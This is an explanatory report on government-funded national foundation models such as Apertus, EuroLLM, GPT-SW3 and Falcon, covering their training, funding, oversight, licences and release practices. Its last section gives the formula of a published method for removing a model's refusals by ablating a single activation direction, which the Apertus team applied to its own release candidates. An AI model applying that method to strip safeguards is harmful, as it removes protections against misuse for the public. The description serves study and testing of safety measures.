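# Government-funded national foundation models and their safety practices

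## What are government-funded national foundation models?

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model, trained on broad data, that other people adapt to many uses. Most are language models, which continue the text they are given. The best known come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which mostly sell access to their models. These companies are called "frontier developers" because their models are at or near the highest current capability. Several governments have also paid for models of their own. The four main cases are Switzerland's Apertus, the EU-funded EuroLLM, Sweden's GPT-SW3 and Abu Dhabi's Falcon.

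Public funding could lead to foundation models being developed more carefully or less carefully. Universities have no market share to defend, but safety work needs specialists and computing time, and public projects tend to be short of both.

### From raw text to an assistant

Pretraining comes first and costs the most. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, and a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, the model puts a probability on every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. Written out, training pushes down the average

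L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and N is the number of tokens. Nothing in this formula concerns truth or harm. A model picks up whatever helps it predict the text, so the choice of text is already a safety decision. For the first Apertus models the text came to 15 trillion tokens, and training ran on up to 4,096 graphics processors, as Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*.

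This stage produces a base model, which is as likely to continue a question as to answer it and has not been trained to refuse requests. Post-training turns it into an instruct model, the version that behaves like an assistant. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the post-training of the newest Apertus models, which is a fair example of current practice. The team first trained the models on about 3.7 million example conversations. It then used reinforcement learning, mostly rewarding answers that a program could check, such as a sum or a piece of code. Next, another model graded several answers to the same prompt, and training pushed Apertus towards the better ones. The smaller of the two Apertus models went through a last short stage that pulled its answers towards a published charter of values.

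Other teams do less post-training, or do it for other purposes. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a single stage of fine-tuning on 10.6 million examples. In *Falcon-H1R* (2026), Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues fine-tuned the specialised reasoning model Falcon-H1R on 3.1 million examples, mostly mathematics, code and science, and then used reinforcement learning to raise its accuracy further.

A developer can also shrink a finished model by distillation, training a small "student" to copy a large "teacher". In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) ran 1.7 trillion tokens through the 8-billion-parameter Apertus and stored its 256 most likely next tokens at every position. They then trained the students on an objective that put 90% of the weight on matching the teacher's probabilities and 10% on the ordinary prediction loss above.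 Producing the whole family took less than 12% of the computation that had gone into the teacher. The students largely inherited the teacher's profile, including its strength in languages and its weakness in mathematics.

### Open weights and fully open

A model has open weights if anyone who accepts the licence can download the trained parameters and run them. It is fully open if the training code and the training data (or scripts that rebuild the data) are also public. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight models, as are most models that people call "open source". Hernández-Cano and colleagues complain that developers of open-weight models often reveal little about the training data beyond its token count. Xu and colleagues define full openness more broadly, to include weights, data, code, recipes and values. By open values, they mean that a public document sets out the principles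 behind the model's behaviour.

The distinction between open-weight and fully open models matters for safety because outsiders can test a model with only its weights, but they need its training data to check the developer's account of what went into it. In both cases, anyone with the weights can train away the model's refusals. Apertus is fully open. Xu and colleagues put EuroLLM in the same class, since its team has released its web data, instruction data and code. Falcon is closer to open-weight, with one large public web dataset released alongside its models.

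### What counts as government-funded

Public funding for a model can take the form of research grants, university salaries, free computing time on a public supercomputer, or the whole budget of a state-owned developer. Apertus relied on university salaries and a public supercomputer, and EuroLLM on EU grants and shared European supercomputers. Falcon comes from an institute of the Abu Dhabi government.

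Some projects are hard to classify. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit founded by a private donor, makes the fully open OLMo models, which share the openness of the public projects but not their government funding. The research collaboration BigScience trained its BLOOM model on a French public supercomputer but answered to no government. The French company Mistral is private, though the state investment bank Bpifrance is a shareholder. Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION project adapts models that others have pretrained, including Apertus. Private companies also take part in projects that are clearly government-funded. Staff from several companies contributed to EuroLLM, and the telecoms operator Swisscom is a partner in the Swiss project.

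A model should count as government-funded if a government paid for most of its training, especially pretraining, which takes most of the money and determines the training data. OLMo and Mistral do not meet this test, and BLOOM is arguable. SEA-LION is a national model built on another developer's base model.

### The four models

In the table, B stands for billion parameters. The hosting service Public AI dates the first release of Apertus to 2 September 2025 in *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) and version 1.5 to 24 July 2026 in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The current token totals for Apertus come from Swiss AI's model card, *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, and the Falcon totals come from its developer, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII).

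| Model | Country | Developer | Releases | Sizes | Pretraining tokens | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Switzerland | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre CSCS | 1.0 (September 2025); Mini (2026); 1.5 (July 2026) | 8B and 70B; Mini 0.5B, 1.5B and 4B | 15 trillion at first; now 19 trillion (8B) and 17 trillion (70B) | 1,811 in the first pretraining corpus |
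| EuroLLM | EU | Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, with other universities and companies | 1.7B (2024); 22B (February 2026) | 1.7B, 9B and 22B | about 4 trillion | 24 official EU languages and 11 others |
| GPT-SW3 | Sweden | AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, with partners | from December 2022 | 0.13B to 40B | 320 billion | Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic and English |
| Falcon | United Arab Emirates | TII, part of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council | 40B (2023); H1R (January 2026); Emirati (2026) | 0.09B to 180B | 1 trillion (40B); 3.5 trillion (180B) | English first, later other European languages and Arabic |

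GPT-SW3 belongs to an earlier period than the rest. Its corpus was about a fiftieth of the one behind the first Apertus.

### Why states paid

Language is a common reason for building these models. The EuroLLM team started its project because, in its view, open models served European languages badly. About 40% of Apertus's pretraining text is in languages other than English. TII's newest language model, Falcon-Emirati, is designed for Emirati vocabulary and expressions.

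Government-funded models have done well mainly in small languages. Xu and colleagues asked bilingual readers from their own team and professional contacts to grade translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. The 8B Apertus 1.5 scored 77 out of 100, while EuroLLM-22B, which does not cover Romansh, scored 3.5 and a small Mistral model scored zero. In the same team's automatic tests, EuroLLM-22B beat Google's larger Gemma 4 31B at translating English into Latvian (59.0 against 54.5, on a measure of overlap with a reference translation) and Lithuanian (56.1 against 52.8). Government-funded models compare less well in bigger languages. On Global-MMLU, a test of general knowledge across many languages, Gemma answered 84.7% of questions correctly and the 70B Apertus 66.5%.

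The second reason is independence from foreign suppliers. EPFL's release announcement, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), describes "sovereign AI infrastructure" as the long-term goal. The canton of Ticino runs Apertus itself to translate official documents, so its migration office can handle personal papers without sending them to a commercial provider. But the independence is partial. Apertus was trained on American Nvidia chips, and Alibaba's models graded its answers in post-training. The EuroLLM team had Chinese and American models write many of its example answers. Apertus 1.5 sometimes tells users that another company made it, and Xu and colleagues suspect that text written by other models is the cause.

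The third reason is research. A university that has trained a model can study every step and teach students how to train one, and outsiders can build on the result. A representative of AI Singapore told Swissinfo, for its article *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, that the organization chose Apertus for a version of SEA-LION because it needed to know exactly what data the model was trained on. Competition is a further motive in Abu Dhabi, where TII presents its Arabic models as part of a push to compete with the world's AI leaders. Imanol Schlag, one of the leads of Apertus, says that the Swiss project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

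In these accounts responsible development is a condition on how to build the model. It is seldom the reason for building one.

### How far they trail

The publicly funded general-purpose models are well behind the best commercial ones, probably by about two years. Xu and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they ran Apertus, EuroLLM and several commercial open-weight models through the same tests, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Scores are percentages.

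| Test | Apertus 1.5 70B | EuroLLM 22B | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Gemma 4 31B (Google) | Qwen3.5 27B (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard academic questions) | 56.4 | 49.1 | 71.1 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.1 | 32.1 | 58.5 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| MATH-500 (school mathematics) | 64.0 | 43.2 | 75.0 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 70.3 | 51.6 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
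| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.8 | 71.2 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| SwitzerlandQA (Swiss knowledge) | 69.8 | 66.3 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

GPQA offers four answers to each question, so 32% is a little better than guessing. Llama 3.3 has as many parameters as the larger Apertus and came out in December 2024, about 19 months before Apertus 1.5, yet it outscores Apertus in every row. Gemma and Qwen also score higher with fewer than half the parameters, so size alone cannot explain the gap. Full openness cannot explain all of it either, because the Allen Institute's OLMo 3.1, which is fully open and also less than half the size, scored 66.0 on MMLU-Pro and 79.6 on MATH-500.

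These figures understate the distance to the frontier because every model in the comparison has public weights, while the most capable models are available only through their owners' interfaces. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss firm that works with Apertus, estimated for Swissinfo that version 1.0 was already about two years behind the best American models at launch. This is one practitioner's judgment of the older version, but the comparison with Llama also suggests that Apertus lags. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested version 1.5 in a question-answering service for the city's residents, found that the gap to commercial models had narrowed but not closed.

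Falcon-H1R is the exception, in one narrow field. This 7-billion-parameter model solved 83.1% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, and Chaabane and colleagues show that it matches open-weight reasoning models several times its size. The 70B Apertus, with its reasoning mode on, solved 21.7% in its own team's tests. The test set-ups differ, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. A state-owned laboratory that concentrates on one skill can evidently get close to its commercial peers at that skill.

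The capability gap affects safety. Xu and colleagues say that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited ability, more than its training to refuse harmful requests. A weak model can be fairly safe to release with modest precautions, but that would be little evidence of how the same team would handle a strong one.

### What "safety practice" covers

In this report, safety practice means everything a developer does to prevent or repair harm from a model, from collecting data to answering complaints. This definition is broad because much of the effort behind publicly funded models goes into the data. Frontier developers often discuss safety more narrowly, in terms of catastrophic misuse, and several publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which risks they test for and what results would stop a release.

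Safety practices start with the training data, from which developers may exclude personal details, toxic text, and pages whose owners have refused AI crawlers. Developers then teach the model what to refuse and which values to express, using examples, a grader's preferences, or a written charter. Tests before release range from standard benchmarks to specialists trying by hand to get help with a weapon. Safety also depends on whether a bad test result would stop a release. Under the Apertus team's rule, a single risk that is both likely and severe can block the model.

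The last part is who responds when harm occurs, and open release changes how they can respond. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it for everyone at once. Swiss AI supplies no output filter with Apertus 1.5. It handles requests to delete personal data by updating the filters on its training data and publishing new weights, and it advises users to download these every six months.

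## Who pays for these models and who decides about them?

Each of the four developers decides for itself whether to release a model, without needing approval from a parliament or a regulator. The public bodies above them set budgets and general aims. The developers differ in how close they are to the government and in how much outsiders can find out about them.

| Model | Who paid | Who develops and releases it | Who stands above the developer |
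|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | The ETH Board, two federal universities, the supercomputing centre CSCS, and Swisscom | Researchers at ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS | The ETH Board, the Swiss government and parliament |
| EuroLLM | EU research programmes, Portugal's recovery plan and EuroHPC | A group of universities and companies | Each partner's own management, and the funders while a grant runs |
| GPT-SW3 | The Swedish innovation agency Vinnova; a private foundation donated the supercomputer | AI Sweden and partners | AI Sweden's host company and its funders |
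| Falcon | The Abu Dhabi government | TII | The Advanced Technology Research Council and, above it, the ruler |

### Apertus: two universities and a supercomputer

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, launched the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023. It started with 10 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) on Alps, the supercomputer that CSCS operates in Lugano. The ETH Board, which governs the two universities and four federal research institutes, later gave the Initiative CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028, according to the Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The universities also contribute their own money, and they jointly founded the Swiss National AI Institute to run the Initiative.

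The grant understates the cost because it leaves out the Alps supercomputer. *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty* (Ibrahim, 2025) put the price of Alps at about CHF 100 million, plus about CHF 10 million a year for management and energy. Apertus used only part of that capacity, and it is hard to say exactly how much. Before training began, the EPFL AI Center's *Switzerland and AI* reported a plan to use about three million GPU hours. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026) reports that training the 70B model took three months. If all 4,096 processors had run continuously, they would have used nearly nine million GPU hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the planned hours would cost about $6 million and the continuous-use estimate about $18 million. Electricity for the training cost more than CHF 1 million, according to *Compliant by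 design* from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW).

These are small sums for a state. *Artificial intelligence in Switzerland* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports that the federal government planned to spend CHF 140 million on Microsoft licences over two years. That is seven times the ETH Board's four-year grant.

The Swiss state owns just over half of Swisscom, the Initiative's strategic partner and main corporate supporter. Swisscom contributes money, offers Apertus to its business customers and supplied an interface for a series of hackathons, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, the announcement of the first release. The announcement does not give the amount Swisscom contributes. Other companies can join through a tiered scheme, and Schlag lists a "customized research wallet" among the options in the top tier. A sponsor with such a wallet can presumably influence which topics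 researchers take up, but the tiers do not include a vote on releases.

Companies can also offer information. In September 2026, a year after Apertus became public, the Swiss technology company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to Lumo, its AI assistant. Anchisi (2026) reports in *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant* that this gave the researchers direct feedback from real-world use for the first time.

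A small group of academics controls the model itself. Schlag, who works at ETH Zurich, leads the project with Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut, both professors at EPFL. Jaggi also sits on the steering committee that oversees all of the Initiative's projects. The supervisory and management bodies of the Swiss National AI Institute have equal numbers of researchers from the two universities and no outside members. The team's rule that a severe and likely risk can block a model therefore depends on the people who built the model or their close colleagues.

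Schlag argues for a public model because he considers today's AI undemocratic. He says a few private companies in America and China hold the power, and he warns that "whoever controls the development controls how the AI behaves". By that reasoning, a few academics control how Apertus behaves. They can answer that they publish the data and code, so a rival group with enough computing time could train a different model, and that they drew on a survey of Swiss residents when they wrote the model's charter of values. But no outsider takes part in the decision to release the model.

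The Initiative's funding conditions also favour release. It planned to distribute 10 to 20 million GPU hours to research projects in 2026, and the EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* asks applicants for "novel open science artifacts", meaning models, data or software that others can use. That page lists no conditions about safety tests. A team that trained a model but withheld it as too risky would have trouble showing what it had delivered.

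### How far Swiss oversight reaches

On paper, the Swiss chain of accountability is complete. According to *The ETH Domain*, by the State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SERI), Parliament approves the budget and has ultimate oversight of the domain, which consists of two universities and four institutes. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, sets strategic objectives for the domain every four years. The ETH Board then signs an agreement with each institution and divides the federal money among them, and the Federal Council reports to Parliament and the public each year, according to SERI's *Federal Council's Strategic Objectives for the ETH Domain*. SERI notes that Parliament can also instruct the Federal Council to pursue or change a particular objective.

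Each step in this chain deals with aims and money, and none involves looking at a particular product. The *Federal Act on the Federal Institutes of Technology* protects the universities from that kind of interference by leaving the ETH Domain to regulate its own affairs. It also allows the universities to work with outside companies within the objectives that the government sets. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Effectiveness of the ETH Board's strategic management and supervision*, which uses figures from 2014, found that the Board's general supervision was limited because the universities are autonomous. If the Board has little control over the universities, ministers and members of parliament have even less over a single research project.

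Politicians who disliked Apertus could cut the universities' budget, but the universities would choose where to save. Parliament approved CHF 10.8 billion for the ETH Domain for 2021 to 2024, and the Initiative's grant for the following four years is about 0.2% of that sum. The Swiss Federal Council cut the domain's funding for 2025 by CHF 100 million, five times the whole AI grant, as part of a general savings programme unrelated to AI.

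The Swiss parliament seems to have paid little attention to the first release of Apertus. The Swiss Science Council's *Session parlementaire* (2025) lists about 60 motions, questions and other requests on research, education and health that members filed between 21 June and 26 September 2025, the period in which Apertus was launched. No title mentions the model, and the closest items are a motion and a question on digital sovereignty. Another request seeks a review of ETH Zurich's and EPFL's cooperation with Israeli universities and the arms industry, so members are willing to challenge the universities' choices on some subjects. The list covers one session and gives only titles, and members may have raised Apertus in a committee or under a broader heading.

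A court could probably act only on narrower grounds. The ETH Domain has an independent appeals commission, as SERI describes, but it usually handles disputes over examinations and employment. The federal data protection commissioner can order a federal body to stop processing personal data unlawfully, and this power might cover a training dataset. Neither body offers a way to object for a citizen who simply thinks a model is too dangerous to publish.

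The sharpest public argument so far has been about scarce computing time. Apertus uses a significant share of the time available to public researchers, and Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, acknowledged to Swissinfo that people disagree about the allocation. Other scientists therefore have reason to watch how the project uses this time, which is a useful form of accountability, but they are less likely to ask whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

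### EuroLLM: four funders and no owner

EuroLLM has no parent institution. *EuroLLM-22B* lists 13 affiliations for its contributors, seven of them companies, including the translation firms Acolad and TransPerfect and the digital health firm Sword Health. The universities include Carnegie Mellon in the United States and Edinburgh in Britain. The partners own what they produce and publish it themselves.

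The acknowledgements in *EuroLLM-22B* trace the money to several public sources:

- UTTER (contract 101070631), a project under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. The acronym stands for Unified Transcription and Translation for Extended Reality.
- DECOLLAGE, a grant from the European Research Council, which funds individual scientists on the merit of their proposals. The holder is André Martins of Instituto Superior Técnico.
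- The Center for Responsible AI, a project under Portugal's Recovery and Resilience Plan, which the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund pays for.
- Three grants of computing time from EuroHPC, the EU body that shares out time on European supercomputers.

The researchers trained a general language model by combining money for translation, basic research and Portuguese industry with free computing time. None of these funders set out to commission a European rival to ChatGPT. Public research is often funded this way, and one result is that no funder was responsible for the whole model or had reason to ask what it could do.

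The contracts contain ethics rules. Every applicant to Horizon Europe completes an ethics self-assessment with a section on artificial intelligence, and a proposal that involves AI must explain how the system will be technically robust. The work must serve civil purposes, and the partners must follow the European code of conduct on research integrity and respect fundamental rights, including data protection. If the self-assessment shows serious issues, the European Commission can order an ethics review, write conditions into the contract, and reduce or end the grant if the partners break them. European Research Council grants come under the same programme rules.

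These rules come from research ethics, a field that deals mainly with the people and animals involved in a study, so they suit a project that records volunteers' voices. For a language model, they cover the training data through privacy law and require applicants to consider misuse in advance. They do not require the partners to test the finished model with hostile prompts, measure whether it could help someone build a weapon, or obtain consent before publishing the weights. The Portuguese funding came with a "do no significant harm" test, but in the EU's recovery fund that phrase refers to environmental harm.

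Where the contract provides for it, the Commission may object if a partner sells its results, or licenses them exclusively, to an organisation in a country outside the programme. The purpose of this clause is to keep the benefits of European research in Europe. An open release is not exclusive, so the Commission cannot object under this clause if a partner publishes the weights worldwide, including in those countries.

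Accountability to the wider public comes through the budget. The European Parliament approves the money for Horizon Europe, and the European Court of Auditors can check how recipients spent it. Such auditors look for ineligible costs and poor value. There is no public record of the Commission, the auditors or a court intervening in a EuroLLM release.

### GPT-SW3: a national centre inside a company

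AI Sweden is a programme within Lindholmen Science Park, a non-profit limited company in Gothenburg, and is not a separate legal entity. It receives grants from Vinnova, the state's innovation agency, and contributions from more than a hundred partners in government, universities and business. It built GPT-SW3 with RISE, a Swedish state-owned research institute, and a research programme financed by the Wallenberg foundations. Vinnova supported the work with several grants.

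The developers trained the GPT-SW3 models on Berzelius, a computer at Linköping University that the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, a private charity, paid for. GPT-SW3 is therefore the least clearly government-funded of the four. It counts as government-funded because Vinnova gave it grants and a public university runs the computer. The foundation has no known say over the model as a result of its gift.

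AI Sweden decided who could use GPT-SW3. For most of the first year, it gave access only to applicants from the Nordic research and language-technology community who could help test the models. It opened them to everyone in late 2023. The developers chose this caution themselves rather than in response to government pressure, at a time when several laboratories were releasing models in stages.

Anyone may ask to see documents held by a Swedish state agency, with exceptions for secrecy, so a citizen can request Vinnova's files on its grants. But AI Sweden settled its release policy in discussions within a company and among its partners, where the right of access is weaker. The Swedish parliament approves Vinnova's budget and state auditors can examine the agency, but neither is known to have considered GPT-SW3.

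### Falcon: a short chain of command

In Abu Dhabi the government and the developer are much closer. The emirate created the Advanced Technology Research Council by law in 2020 to direct its research spending, and TII is the council's laboratory. A sister organisation, VentureOne, turns research into companies, and in November 2023 the council launched AI71, which sells AI services built on Falcon to government bodies and businesses. In 2024 TII announced a Falcon Foundation to support open development of the models, with a commitment of $300 million. That is many times the cash that the ETH Board gave the Swiss, but it is a pledge, and TII has not published what Falcon has cost.

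A single council therefore oversees both the laboratory that gives the models away and the company that earns money from them. Its long-serving secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, has also advised the president of the United Arab Emirates, who rules Abu Dhabi, so a question about a risky release could reach the head of state in very few steps.

A decision about Abu Dhabi's Falcon models would not go through an elected body with the power to decide. Half of the UAE's Federal National Council is appointed, and the rulers choose who may vote for the other half. The council advises the federal government and does not control an emirate's research budget. Abu Dhabi's audit authority reports to the emirate's leadership. Strict laws limit journalists' criticism of the state. If an official delayed a Falcon model on safety grounds, the public would probably not hear of it.

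Outside developers once got TII to change a decision. In May 2023, TII released Falcon 40B under a licence that claimed a 10% royalty from companies earning more than $1 million from the model. Developers objected, and within days TII dropped the royalty and adopted a standard open-source licence. They had influence because TII wanted them to use the model and they could choose another one. Such pressure works well on price and convenience, but developers would be unlikely to press as hard for a more cautious release as they did for a freer one.

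### Public money and democratic control

Switzerland and Abu Dhabi both pay for a national model through state-owned institutions, but Abu Dhabi's political leaders have more power to stop a release. The ruler's government could halt Falcon with an instruction to the council. Swiss ministers would have to work through the ETH Board and two universities whose independence the law protects, and might fail.

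If control means that citizens can learn what the developer did and punish the politicians responsible, Switzerland is far ahead. The Swiss public knows who leads the project and roughly what it costs, specialists can inspect the training data, and newspapers criticise the model freely. The universities' independence also makes it hard for a minister to dictate Apertus's answers. A government with the power to stop a dangerous model at will could also order one that flatters it.

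Supporters of national models often treat independence from foreign suppliers and public control over the domestic model as the same thing. Bosselut argued in Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants* that without a model like Apertus, Switzerland would have "no control over the future of AI". He was talking about independence from foreign suppliers. A country can gain that independence without giving voters any say over its model, as Abu Dhabi has done.

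There is no record of a parliament, auditor or court stopping or delaying a release in any of the four cases. This is weak evidence of poor oversight, because the models have been too limited to alarm anyone. A more serious weakness is that annual reports and audits come after release, when the developer can no longer recall copies of the weights. Apertus was downloaded more than six million times in about a year, and a parliamentary inquiry that found a serious fault in it could change only the next version.

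## How openly are the models released, and who handles harm afterwards?

All four developers now let anyone download their models, and none can recall copies that have already been downloaded. AI Sweden first gave access to a small group of approved testers and later opened it to everyone. TII rewrote its licence several times. The Swiss and EuroLLM teams released their weights openly from the start. Apache 2.0, listed in the table, is a common open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell the licensed work if they keep its notices.

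| Release | Licence | Who can download the weights | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3, first release (December 2022) | A "responsible AI" licence adapted from BLOOM's | Nordic applicants whom AI Sweden approved | 13 listed uses |
| GPT-SW3, open release (November 2023) | AI Sweden's own licence | Anyone | A general duty of lawful and ethical use |
| Falcon 40B, after the royalty dispute (2023) | Apache 2.0 | Anyone | None |
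| Falcon 180B (September 2023) | TII's own licence | Anyone, but companies hosting it needed TII's permission | Those in TII's use policy |
| Falcon 3 (December 2024) | TII's own licence | Anyone | Four listed uses |
| Apertus 1.5 (July 2026) | Apache 2.0 and a use policy | Anyone who accepts both and shares an email address | Those in the use policy |
| EuroLLM | Apache 2.0 | Anyone | None |

### Sweden's approved testers

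AI Sweden offered its GPT-SW3 models to people who promised to avoid harmful uses and to share what they learned. Gillblad (2023) explained this approach in *GPT-SW3 Pre-release*, warning that people could use the models to write hateful, offensive or misleading text, and that the models might contain sensitive information and biases from their training data. But Gillblad argued that only experiments on real problems would show how to reduce these risks. AI Sweden also needed help, and its invitation to partners asked for "more hands on deck" to explore and test the model.

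Applicants for GPT-SW3 had to accept a licence and then wait for manual approval, according to *Pre-release of GPT-SW3*, an announcement from WASP, the Wallenberg-financed research programme that took part in the project. AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3 license* required applicants to have a link to a Nordic company, university or public body, a contact address there and a short description of the planned use. Individual applicants also had to point to a recent piece of work, such as an article or a product. AI Sweden could turn down anyone who failed a condition.

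AI Sweden adapted this licence from the one that BigScience used for BLOOM. Licences of this type give broad rights to use and share a model but attach a list of forbidden uses, and anyone who passes the model on must impose the same list. AI Sweden's 13 entries banned:

- breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors, spreading false information in order to hurt others, and spreading personal information that could hurt someone;
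- publishing machine-written text without a disclaimer, impersonating people, and defaming or harassing them;
- fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights, discrimination on the basis of behaviour or personality, discrimination on legally protected grounds, and manipulation of vulnerable groups;
- medical advice and the interpretation of medical results, and information for use in justice, policing, immigration or asylum cases.

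Users also had to give AI Sweden feedback and report every third party they gave access to. AI Sweden reserved the right to restrict use remotely if someone broke the terms, but it had no obvious way to do this, because a downloaded model is a file of numbers with no connection to its developer. The terms granted a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence, yet they required users who rejected a later change in the terms to erase the model.

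In November 2023 AI Sweden opened GPT-SW3 to everyone. Sahlgren (2023) wrote in *Open release of GPT-SW3* that the restricted phase had served to identify problems with the models' behaviour and to limit misuse, and that an open release was the natural next step given the testers' feedback. Sahlgren did not describe that feedback, so outsiders cannot tell how many problems the testers found or what result would have kept the models closed. Meta had already published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, so by November restricting a smaller Nordic model did little to protect the public.

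The new licence, from AI Sweden (2023), allows commercial use anywhere in the world. It replaces the list of 13 forbidden uses with a promise by users to follow the "GPT-SW3 Model Guidelines and Use Policies", which the licence describes as rules for safe, ethical and responsible use without stating any of them. AI Sweden's host company, Lindholmen Science Park, may respond to a violation by revoking access, suing or making the violation public. It limits its own liability to €500 or whatever the user paid in the previous year, whichever is less, which for a free model is usually nothing.

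The ban on medical advice may have hindered uses that Swedish public bodies wanted. AI Sweden trained the new instruct models partly on material from FASS, the Swedish catalogue of medicines. When it announced the open release, AI Sweden gave the example of Region Halland, a regional authority that was exploring the use of language models to summarise medical records and predict adverse events.

### Falcon's changing terms

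After developers objected to the royalty on Falcon 40B in 2023, TII switched that model to the Apache 2.0 license and presented the change as a response to worldwide demand for access to AI. Apache 2.0 does not restrict how people use a model. In September, TII released the much larger Falcon 180B, again under its own terms.

The Falcon 180B licence starts from the Apache text and adds restrictions (TII, 2024). Companies that wanted to offer the model as a hosted service had to apply to TII for a separate licence, while TII promised free use to everyone else. This restriction protected TII's chance of earning money from the model. The licence also added an acceptable use policy, and anyone who passed the model on had to bind recipients to it. In May 2024 TII dropped the hosting restriction for the smaller Falcon 2 11B but kept the use policy.

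The policy for Falcon 3 is very short. In TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), dated December, users agree not to use the model:

1. in any way that breaks an applicable law or regulation;
2. to exploit or harm minors or other living beings, or to attempt it;
3. to generate or spread verifiably false information with the purpose of harming others;
4. to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others.

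TII's later models, including Falcon-H1R, come with a general Falcon licence of the same design.

AI Sweden's first licence contained all four rules in nearly the same words, although its rule on exploitation covered only minors. TII has no rule against impersonation, discrimination, automated decisions about people's rights, or use in policing and immigration. Its policy covers weapons and cyberattacks only as illegal acts. What the first rule prohibits also depends on the user's location. In a country that outlaws criticism of its rulers, using Falcon to write such criticism breaks the policy.

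TII can change the policy at any time, and in the licence it tells users to keep checking the web page for the latest version. A new rule could arguably bind someone who downloaded the model a year earlier, but that person may never hear of it.

### Apertus and EuroLLM

The Apertus team releases its models under Apache 2.0 so that organisations can run and adapt them without depending on a vendor. To download Apertus 1.5, a user accepts the Apache licence and a separate use policy, and shares a username and email address with the team. Nobody reviews the request. Xu and colleagues say that this step records the user's agreement and lets the team send updates to deployers. Among the four projects, this contact list comes closest to a recall system, but it reaches only people who downloaded the model from the official page.

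The policy also moves legal risk from the universities to users. Under the version for Apertus 1.0, users were asked to protect ETH Zurich and EPFL against third-party claims over their use of the model. The policy also treated each user as an independent controller of any personal data involved, meaning that the user is responsible under data protection law for how it handles that data.

It is doubtful that the policy binds everyone who holds a copy. One participant on the Open Source Initiative's forum argued that a person who accepts the policy can pass on the unmodified model under Apache 2.0, and that the next recipient then has to follow only Apache 2.0. AI Sweden and TII tried to prevent this by requiring users to pass the restrictions on to later recipients, whereas the Swiss team relies partly on goodwill. *Apertus 1.5 8B*, an outside developer's text-only conversion of the model,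 has the same acceptance step as the original because the developer chose to copy it.

The EuroLLM team releases its models under the Apache 2.0 license without adding a policy of its own, and says the release is meant to support future research. On the pages for its earlier models, the team warned that it had not aligned the models with human preferences and that they might produce harmful content.

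### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for everyone at once, log each request, block an answer or close a user's account. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses these powers over copies that other people download.

The Apertus team cannot recall the model. If the team deleted the official files, copies on other people's computers would keep working, and so would models that others had derived from them. Lavrovsky, the Apertus community leader, told Swissinfo that he knew of more than a hundred derivative versions.

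The developer also cannot see how people use the model, so it would not know if a criminal ran it on a private machine. Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 organisations or services running Apertus, which had been downloaded millions of times. Many downloads are automatic or never put to use, so the number of deployments is unknown.

Without that information, a use policy is hard to enforce. The developer has to learn of a violation, identify the person behind it and go to court, possibly in another country. AI Sweden can announce that it has revoked a licence, but the model will still work. None of the four developers is known to have taken action against a user. Such policies still have some value because companies and public bodies with lawyers will usually respect them, but these users were probably not the main danger.

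Finally, users can train away the model's refusals, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. There is also a method that needs no training at all. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues compared a model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes while reading a prompt, on harmful and harmless requests. Subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction r:

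r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless),

where h is the activation at a chosen point in the network. Scaling r to length one gives r̂. The attacker then removes this component wherever it appears:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂.

The altered model mostly stops refusing and keeps nearly all of its other abilities. Anyone with the weights can build the change into them permanently and publish the result. Xu and colleagues applied this method to their own release candidates so that testers could see how the models would behave with the refusals removed. The method also helps explain why the Apertus team chose not to make jailbreak resistance a goal for its first release.

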